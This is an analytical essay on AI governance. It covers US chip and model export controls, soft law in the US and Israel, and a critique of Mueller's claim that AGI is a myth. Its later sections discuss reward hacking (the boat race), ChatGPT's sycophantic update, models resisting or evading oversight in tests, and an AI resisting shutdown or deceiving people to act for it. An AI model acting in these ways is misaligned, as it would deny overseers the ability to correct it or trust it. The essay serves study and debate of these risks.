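The Biden administration issued the framework on 13 January 2025, in its last week. Until then, as Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* explains, the government had controlled exports of advanced chips case by case. The new rule sorted countries into three tiers, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares to first class, coach and no ticket. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, and most other countries faced strict caps. The caps were meant to limit the number of spare chips that could reach China, because Washington could not police every data centre in the world.

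The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) agreed that partners such as India, Israel and Poland deserved better treatment, but wanted to keep some form of tiers. It warned that removing most controls outside China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue. Steptoe expected deals between governments to replace the rule, and thought a patchwork of such deals would make it easier to divert chips to China.

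Since then Washington has loosened some controls and considered tightening others. It now licenses sales to China of chips just below the American frontier, under conditions listed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Total shipments to China are limited to half of the equivalent shipments to American users, and sellers must know who will use the chips and prevent unauthorised remote access. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited American consortia to export complete packages of AI technology. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes this as an attempt to spread American standards along with the hardware. Congress has also been considering stricter bills, including the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their chips have stayed in permitted locations.

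Chatham House, the journal's own institute, has published a comment criticising this policy. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (29 April 2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Smuggling is reportedly widespread, and developers can now get more out of the same hardware through better algorithms. DeepSeek released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors despite the controls. The comment adds that countries also compete over how quickly their economies adopt AI, and smaller models can be enough for that.

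The comment is right that the controls have gaps, but DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies, and a company with more chips can use efficient algorithms too. Its proposed remedy also relies on hardware. It would keep the existing controls and have governments combine compute thresholds with checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud and limits on what users can ask the models to do.

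Export controls also raise a legal problem. World trade rules let governments restrict trade to protect essential security interests, but Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, argue that commercial and dual-use AI models and chips do not qualify for this exception. Even if they are right, a ruling against the United States might change little, because the World Trade Organization's appeals body has not functioned since 2019. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) makes the more basic objection that American chip controls are creating a legal hierarchy among states, since a country without powerful chips cannot train competitive models. Scrapping the three tiers did not end that inequality.

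### From chips to models

The diffusion framework would also have controlled exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of the most powerful closed models. That part disappeared with the rest of the rule, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. Tech Policy Press called the episode the "Mythos recall" and wrote of the White House's "missing AI safety playbook". In October the legal publication Lawfare called the new arrangements a de facto licensing system, although the executive order behind them disclaims any licensing requirement.

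American controls have therefore spread from chips to models, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes bills that would extend them further, including one on remote access to computing. This is the pattern one would expect from Mueller's argument, with governments turning to another part of the ecosystem when control of one proves leaky. Chatham House even recommends extending controls in this way, arguing that an adversary would find it harder to get around several at once.

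But the recall also shows that a government can control a particular AI system without total control of computing. Washington only needed legal power over one American company. Controlling an open model that people have already downloaded around the world would be much harder, because no single company could withdraw every copy. Mueller's claim is more convincing for open models, which many of this autumn's attackers used.

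### Soft law in the United States and Israel

Governments can also try to steer AI without compulsion. *The soft-law governance of digital ecosystems* (Barda, Shaked and Murtazashvili, 2026) uses Mueller's view of AI as part of an ecosystem of computing, data, networks and models, and examines how soft law, which has no legal force, governs that ecosystem.

They compare soft law in the United States and Israel. In the United States, it is market-led and works through government purchasing, voluntary frameworks and deference to the way companies govern themselves. An agency might, for example, buy only from suppliers that follow a voluntary standard, which gives companies a commercial reason to adopt it. In Israel, soft law is coordinated, with a national strategy and ministries that align their policies.

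Barda and colleagues compare the two countries on accountability (how intensively anyone checks AI systems and who oversees the checking) and diffusion (the speed and scope of adoption). They find that both countries sustain innovation while managing risk, but differ systematically on both criteria. Their main conclusion is that there is no single soft-law regime, which is a useful correction for anyone who treats "voluntary" as one policy. However, two countries are too few to show which features cause the differences. Both also have strong technology industries with close ties to the military, so the results may not carry over to countries that mostly import their AI.

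The more serious problem is that voluntary rules tend to fail when a company gains a lot by breaking them. Suppose two companies promise to test their models for three months before release. If one releases early, it can win customers while the other is still testing. Each knows the other could do this, so even a company that wants to keep its promise has a reason to break it. Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* reports that speakers at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum questioned whether large AI companies and governments had enough incentive to join international frameworks.

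Soft law works better when companies share an interest in a common standard, or when a buyer or regulator can punish those who ignore it. *Regulation of Digital Markets with Competition Soft Law* tested whether soft law costs less to make and is more flexible than hard law, and found signs that it can make the governance of digital markets more efficient. But soft law may still be easy to ignore, and competition guidance has the advantage that authorities can enforce the law behind it. United Nations University's *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately* sensibly assigns governance to anticipate risks and law to set minimum standards and liability, roles in which neither can replace the other.

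Government purchasing also gives officials leverage that they can use against safeguards. The Internet Governance Project reports that on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In effect, the government in a market-led system had punished a supplier for keeping its own limits. In any case, the June recall, only five months after the comparison went online, meant that "market-led" no longer fully described the American approach.

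### Where the 2025 issue came from

Much of the AI issue very probably grew out of the Internet Governance Project, which Mueller directs. The project's *Does AI Need Governance?* (2024), the programme of the Atlanta workshop, lists Mueller speaking on the digital ecosystem and the "myth" of artificial general intelligence, Kuerbis on data, and Mayer-Schönberger in the opening session. All three later wrote on similar themes for the issue.

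The Institute for Humane Studies, an American organisation that promotes classical liberal ideas, then hosted two online workshops in partnership with Mueller and his colleague Karim Farhat, in November 2024 and February 2025. In *Governing AI in a Free Society*, the organisers invited work on "spontaneous and emergent order in AI governance" and said that papers would be considered for a special issue of an academic journal. They did not name the journal, but the subject and timing are consistent with it being the Journal of Cyber Policy.

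At least three of the eight people who wrote the issue's six AI articles have a link to the Project. Mueller and Kuerbis work there, and Mayer-Schönberger spoke at its workshop. Mueller also conducted the issue's interview with Doreen Bogdan-Martin. These links help to explain why so much of the issue treats AI as a continuation of earlier computing and looks to markets or voluntary rules for solutions. They do not make the arguments wrong, and journals often build themed issues from workshops.

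The workshop's speakers included three people who did not write for the issue. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, explained how control of computing power could give governments influence over which AI systems people build. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) had made the full case for this, arguing that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because authorities can detect it, count it and deny access to it, and because very few companies make the most advanced chips. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that safety depends on how people use a model and is not a property of the model itself. Jyoti Panday, also of the Project, spoke about India's claims to sovereignty over data from its own population.

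Judging by the titles, the issue also includes no one who thinks that advanced AI could escape human control. The workshop's 30 attendees had agreed that the threat of human extinction should no longer be used to justify AI policy.

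## Milton Mueller's argument that AGI is a myth

In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the journal's most direct contribution to the debate about AI risk, Mueller gives his own reasons for taking human extinction off the policy agenda. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Mueller calls it "an unscientific myth" and argues that governments that believe in it will regulate the wrong things. He is right that the term is vague and to fear an arms race between states, but his argument that advanced AI could not become dangerous on its own is much weaker.

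### From white paper to article

Mueller first published the argument in May 2024 in a 20-page white paper, *The Myth of AGI*. Mueller (2024) attributed fears that AI will cause human extinction to three fallacies: that a machine can have a "general intelligence", that it would have goals and a wish to survive as people do, and that superior calculation would give it unlimited power over resources and institutions. His Internet Governance Project called the paper "the first systematic evaluation" of the assumptions behind such fears, although philosophers had been working on those assumptions for more than a decade.

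The 2025 article keeps the three fallacies but words them differently. Its abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, describes the first as the belief that machine intelligence can reach a "limitless" generality. Mueller's claim is now easier to defend, because hardly anything is limitless, but it matters less, because an AI could be dangerous long before its abilities were limitless. He also sharpened his policy warning, from stifled competition and centralised power in 2024 to "potentially authoritarian" control of all information technology in 2025.

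### Mueller's case

Mueller disputes all three assumptions behind the predicted AGI disaster, which are that a machine will be good at nearly everything, that it will pursue something people do not want, and that it will have the power to get it.

Mueller argues that nobody has defined "general" machine intelligence or established how much of it would make a machine a rival to humans instead of a tool. Machines also need an external measure of success to learn. A chess program can improve by playing itself because the rules determine who wins, but general intelligence has no equivalent rule, so Mueller doubts that a machine could train itself to be better at everything.

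Mueller regards AI misbehaviour as an ordinary problem of specification. His example is a boat-racing video game in which an AI circled the course instead of finishing the race because the designers had rewarded the wrong thing, and circling scored more points. In Georgia Tech's press release for the article, he compares this to companies that obey the letter of a regulation but defeat its purpose. He says the difference is that computer scientists can "reprogram" the machine.

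Finally, Mueller argues that intelligence does not give an AI physical power. An AI would need robots to act for it, and a power supply and infrastructure it could maintain without people. Computation takes energy and money, and rivals compete for both. He also appeals to diminishing marginal utility, the economic rule that each extra unit of a good is worth less to its owner than the one before. By this rule, an AI that already had plenty would have little reason to seize more.

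### Danger without a definition

The term AGI is poorly defined. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes a scale from Google DeepMind researchers with six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who no longer thinks of AGI as "like a moment in time". Early in 2026, a commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI had already arrived, because language models have enough breadth and depth to qualify. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replied that engineers build these models to pass for intelligent, so judging them by signs of intelligence is circular.

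Critics who do not share Mueller's politics also object to the concept of AGI. Hanna and Bender (2025), in an essay also called *The Myth of AGI*, criticise it as fuzzy but influential. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-star Goal*, argue that talk of AGI has caused controversy in the field when it should have helped researchers agree on goals.

But the danger does not depend on how AGI is defined. An AI that could break into any power grid would be dangerous whether or not it could also write a good novel. Salvaggio, who denies that language models think, accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that codes. The same is true of a machine that behaves as if it can hack.

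Mueller's claims about what current AI can do are outdated. He describes language models as bad at arithmetic and machine learning as confined to narrow domains. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, a gold-medal score. Language models are not confined to mathematics either, since Mueller's own Internet Governance Project accepts that Anthropic's Claude can find vulnerabilities in software.

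Both Olympiad models failed to solve the sixth problem, but Georgia Tech's statement that fast calculation does not make AI "capable of complex problem-solving" is no longer a useful description of them.

Mathematics gives some support to Mueller's point about measures of success. Software can often check whether a proof is valid, so a model can get clear feedback on a huge number of attempts, but no program can check whether a peace treaty is a good one. However, proof-checking software is an external measure that does not need a person to judge each attempt, so the need for such a measure does not guarantee that people will determine how fast AI improves.

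Models' abilities are also still uneven. Salvaggio points out that a language model can pass the bar exam without behaving as if it knows the law in ways that matter in practice, such as valuing truth. This is a good argument against limitless generality, and a reason not to trust a model with a job just because it did well on a test. But we can infer little from it about how much harm the same model could do with the things it is good at.

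### Goals without desires

Mueller thinks people who fear AI are imagining a machine with human feelings. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow expresses a similar doubt in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity. He accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether we should reason about AI as if it had agency and preferences.

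However, the main arguments for AI risk do not depend on machines having feelings. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He also argued that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, a thesis called instrumental convergence. For example, a machine cannot finish its task if it is switched off, and more resources help with most tasks. A capable planner could therefore resist being switched off even if it did not fear death.

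Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, themselves reject anthropomorphism. In the book's online supplement *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they dismiss the idea that AIs would turn on people because they resented unpaid work. Their example of a goal without a desire is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It had no passion for chess but behaved as though it wanted to win. Eight years earlier, Kasparov had called the idea of a computer champion "ridiculous", partly because he assumed that a machine without human intuition would play like a human with something missing.

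This answers the charge of anthropomorphism, but it does not show that advanced AI will have dangerous goals. Deep Blue pursued victory only through its chess moves and never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it. The main disagreement is about whether training will produce systems that pursue goals over long periods and outside their assigned tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange actions that nobody asked for, as it did with Mueller's boat. Both sides accept that example but disagree about what happens when such a system becomes much more capable.

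The appeal to diminishing marginal utility relies on a feature of human preferences that an AI's objective need not share. If the objective just counts paperclips, the millionth is worth as much as the first. A designer could add diminishing returns, but the safety would then come from the design rather than from economics.

Goals that stay satisfied are also hard to write. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals*, quotes Bostrom on an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it may keep acquiring resources to check. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* warns that even an agent content with "enough" may have reason to become one that is not. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Can the AI be satisfied* that an AI with many goals will never be satisfied if it has one that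 it can never fully meet. People want a limited amount of oxygen, for example, but still want more of other things.

These arguments assume an agent that pursues its objective very literally, and limits on that objective can help. The same forum essay cites J. Dmitri Gallow, who imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Taking over the world would only delay the milk. The essay objects that the AI might still take over the world afterwards to make sure it had delivered the milk, and suggests a time limit such as ten minutes. Mueller could therefore be right about AI systems with small, short tasks. But companies increasingly want agents that can work alone for days, and those are harder to limit in this way.

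### Can people notice and correct every failure?

The boat race is a poor test of Mueller's claim that people can correct misaligned AI. Anyone watching could see that the boat was going in circles, but the failures that matter most are the ones nobody sees. A list of corrected errors cannot show how many went unnoticed. His comparison with regulated industries has the same problem, since a company can exploit a loophole for years before a regulator finds it.

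Mueller also wrote that misaligned behaviour had not appeared in deployed systems, but it had. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI admitted that the update had looked good in standard tests and that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt something was off.

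This case supports both sides. People noticed and corrected the problem, as Mueller would expect, but only after it had reached the public, even though flattery is fairly easy to spot. "Reprogram" also makes the repair sound easier than it is. The designers of a boat race can change the scoring rule, but a language model has no line of code for flattery that engineers could edit. They have to change the training and then test whether the behaviour has gone, and the tests may miss it again.

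Correction also depends on the system not resisting it. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported that models sometimes resisted or evaded human oversight in tests. These results are a good reason not to assume that people will always be able to correct a more capable model, though they do not mean that current models could escape control outside tests.

### How far away the physical limits are

According to Georgia Tech's summary, basic laws of physics would prevent a super AI. Physics does limit computation, but those limits would protect people only if they kept machines from getting much beyond human ability.

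In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much more energy-efficient chips could become. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. They assume that a simple calculation with 8-bit numbers needs about ten erasures, so a perfect conventional chip could do about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Today's chips do about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve roughly three-million-fold.

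They think better software could add a further factor of around ten trillion. This estimate is much less certain, because it compares a hypothetical future model with the computation a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, then adds a guess about how far a mind could improve on the brain. They call their work a rough research note, and they leave out regulation and other human constraints. But even if they are wrong by a factor of a million, there would still be plenty of room for improvement.

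*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* makes a better version of the physical argument. It disputes Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows. If the brain is close to the limit, an AI has less room to improve itself quickly, so a sudden explosion of intelligence is less likely. But that would not cap what a large machine can do. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so a data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as a million people. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that machines can copy themselves and need no sleep, and that groups of people have often used fairly small technological advantages to defeat others.

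Mueller's argument about infrastructure is stronger. AI depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres, and a system that destroyed its suppliers would soon stop working. This gives people leverage, at least for now. But an AI would not need its own robots to act in the world if it could pay people to act for it or deceive them into doing so.

Someone who shares Mueller's faith in markets might add that an AI would gain more from trading with people than from harming them. Under the law of comparative advantage, even a country that is worse at making everything can trade profitably with a better one. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that the law compares trade with no trade and assumes that both sides continue to exist. Comparative advantage did not save horses when cars arrived, because their work was no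 longer always worth the cost of their hay.

Yudkowsky also calculates that sparing Earth's share of the Sun's light would be like a man with $170 billion giving away $77, and he expects that a man with no interest in the cause would refuse. The analogy omits that the same man does not take $77 from strangers, partly because the law would stop him. Mueller puts a lot of trust in institutions like the law, but he would need to show that they could still restrain something far more capable than the people who run them.

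### Rules for applications or for models

Mueller wants the law to hold people responsible for what they do with AI and to regulate each application in its own sector. Copyright law would deal with data scraping, and the Food and Drug Administration would deal with medical AI. He rejects both government control of computing power and licences for the most capable models, known as frontier models.

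Sector rules are necessary. A medical regulator already knows the harm a missed diagnosis can do, while a general AI agency would have to learn it. But the same model can draft a contract and look for flaws in a bank's software, and it can hack before anyone has built an application for a regulator to inspect. It makes sense to test the model too for dangers of this kind. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports such testing, with a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

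Washington started to do this in 2026, though not in a way that many advocates of regulation would like. President Trump's order of 2 June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to covered frontier models before release, and the recall of Anthropic's models followed ten days later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme was in fact involuntary pre-approval. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, agreed that it was voluntary "in name only". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that this volatile approach undercuts global safety and governance.

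Mueller can fairly claim to have warned about this kind of power. In *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), his Internet Governance Project objected to a classified review of new models by security agencies, and compared it to the American government's decades-long effort to keep strong encryption from civilians. But Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* draws the opposite lesson from a White House request about Anthropic's Mythos model. The government had no specific legal power to block the model and no threshold for doing so, and Transformer argues that governments improvise when they lack proper regulation. A licensing law with published tests and a right of appeal would at least have given Anthropic a formal way to contest the request.

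The episode also weakens Mueller's explanation of bad policy. Officials were worried about Mythos's ability to find software vulnerabilities, a familiar cybersecurity problem, and not about an all-powerful machine. They would probably have intervened even if nobody had believed in AGI.

The best part of Mueller's case is his warning about an arms race. The Project thinks the real risk is "the militarization of AI", and that a global pause would fail because each state would have an incentive to defect and nobody could enforce the agreement against a great power. In its own work on a neutral body to identify who is behind cyber attacks, it learned that the hard part is getting rival governments to commit. James Johnson's nuclear scenarios have gaps, but they give another reason to take the rivalry seriously.

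The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) adds that many people in the industry want both to slow AI development for safety and to beat China. In July, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the United States to support an international effort to pace AI development. The Project points out that such an effort would need China's cooperation, while Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. The Project would rather let the technology develop under market constraints.

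That criticism is fair, but a pause can be worth having even if it is hard to arrange. Markets do not solve the problem either, because competition undermines restraint just as it undermines voluntary rules. The Project also notes that humans are "still around" three years after the first call for a pause, but this is weak evidence because the worry was mostly about future systems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* is more careful, arguing that policymakers should spend most of their time on urgent risks but also need to understand the existential one.

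### Reception

The article has had more publicity than scrutiny. Georgia Tech issued a press release on 20 January 2026, and Neuroscience News reprinted most of it, adding a summary and a set of questions and answers but quoting no outside expert. One answer describes AI misbehaviour as "a math error, not a rebellion", which is catchier and more confident than anything in the release. The trade publication Architecture & Governance used a more cautious headline, *Maybe All-Powerful AI Isn’t the Existential Threat It Is Made Out To Be*, but the article, by Holt Hackney, opens with the same text as the release.

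Some academics had already read the white paper. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite it in their own case against AGI as a goal, and the French law professor Marie-Anne Frison-Roche made it available to her students.
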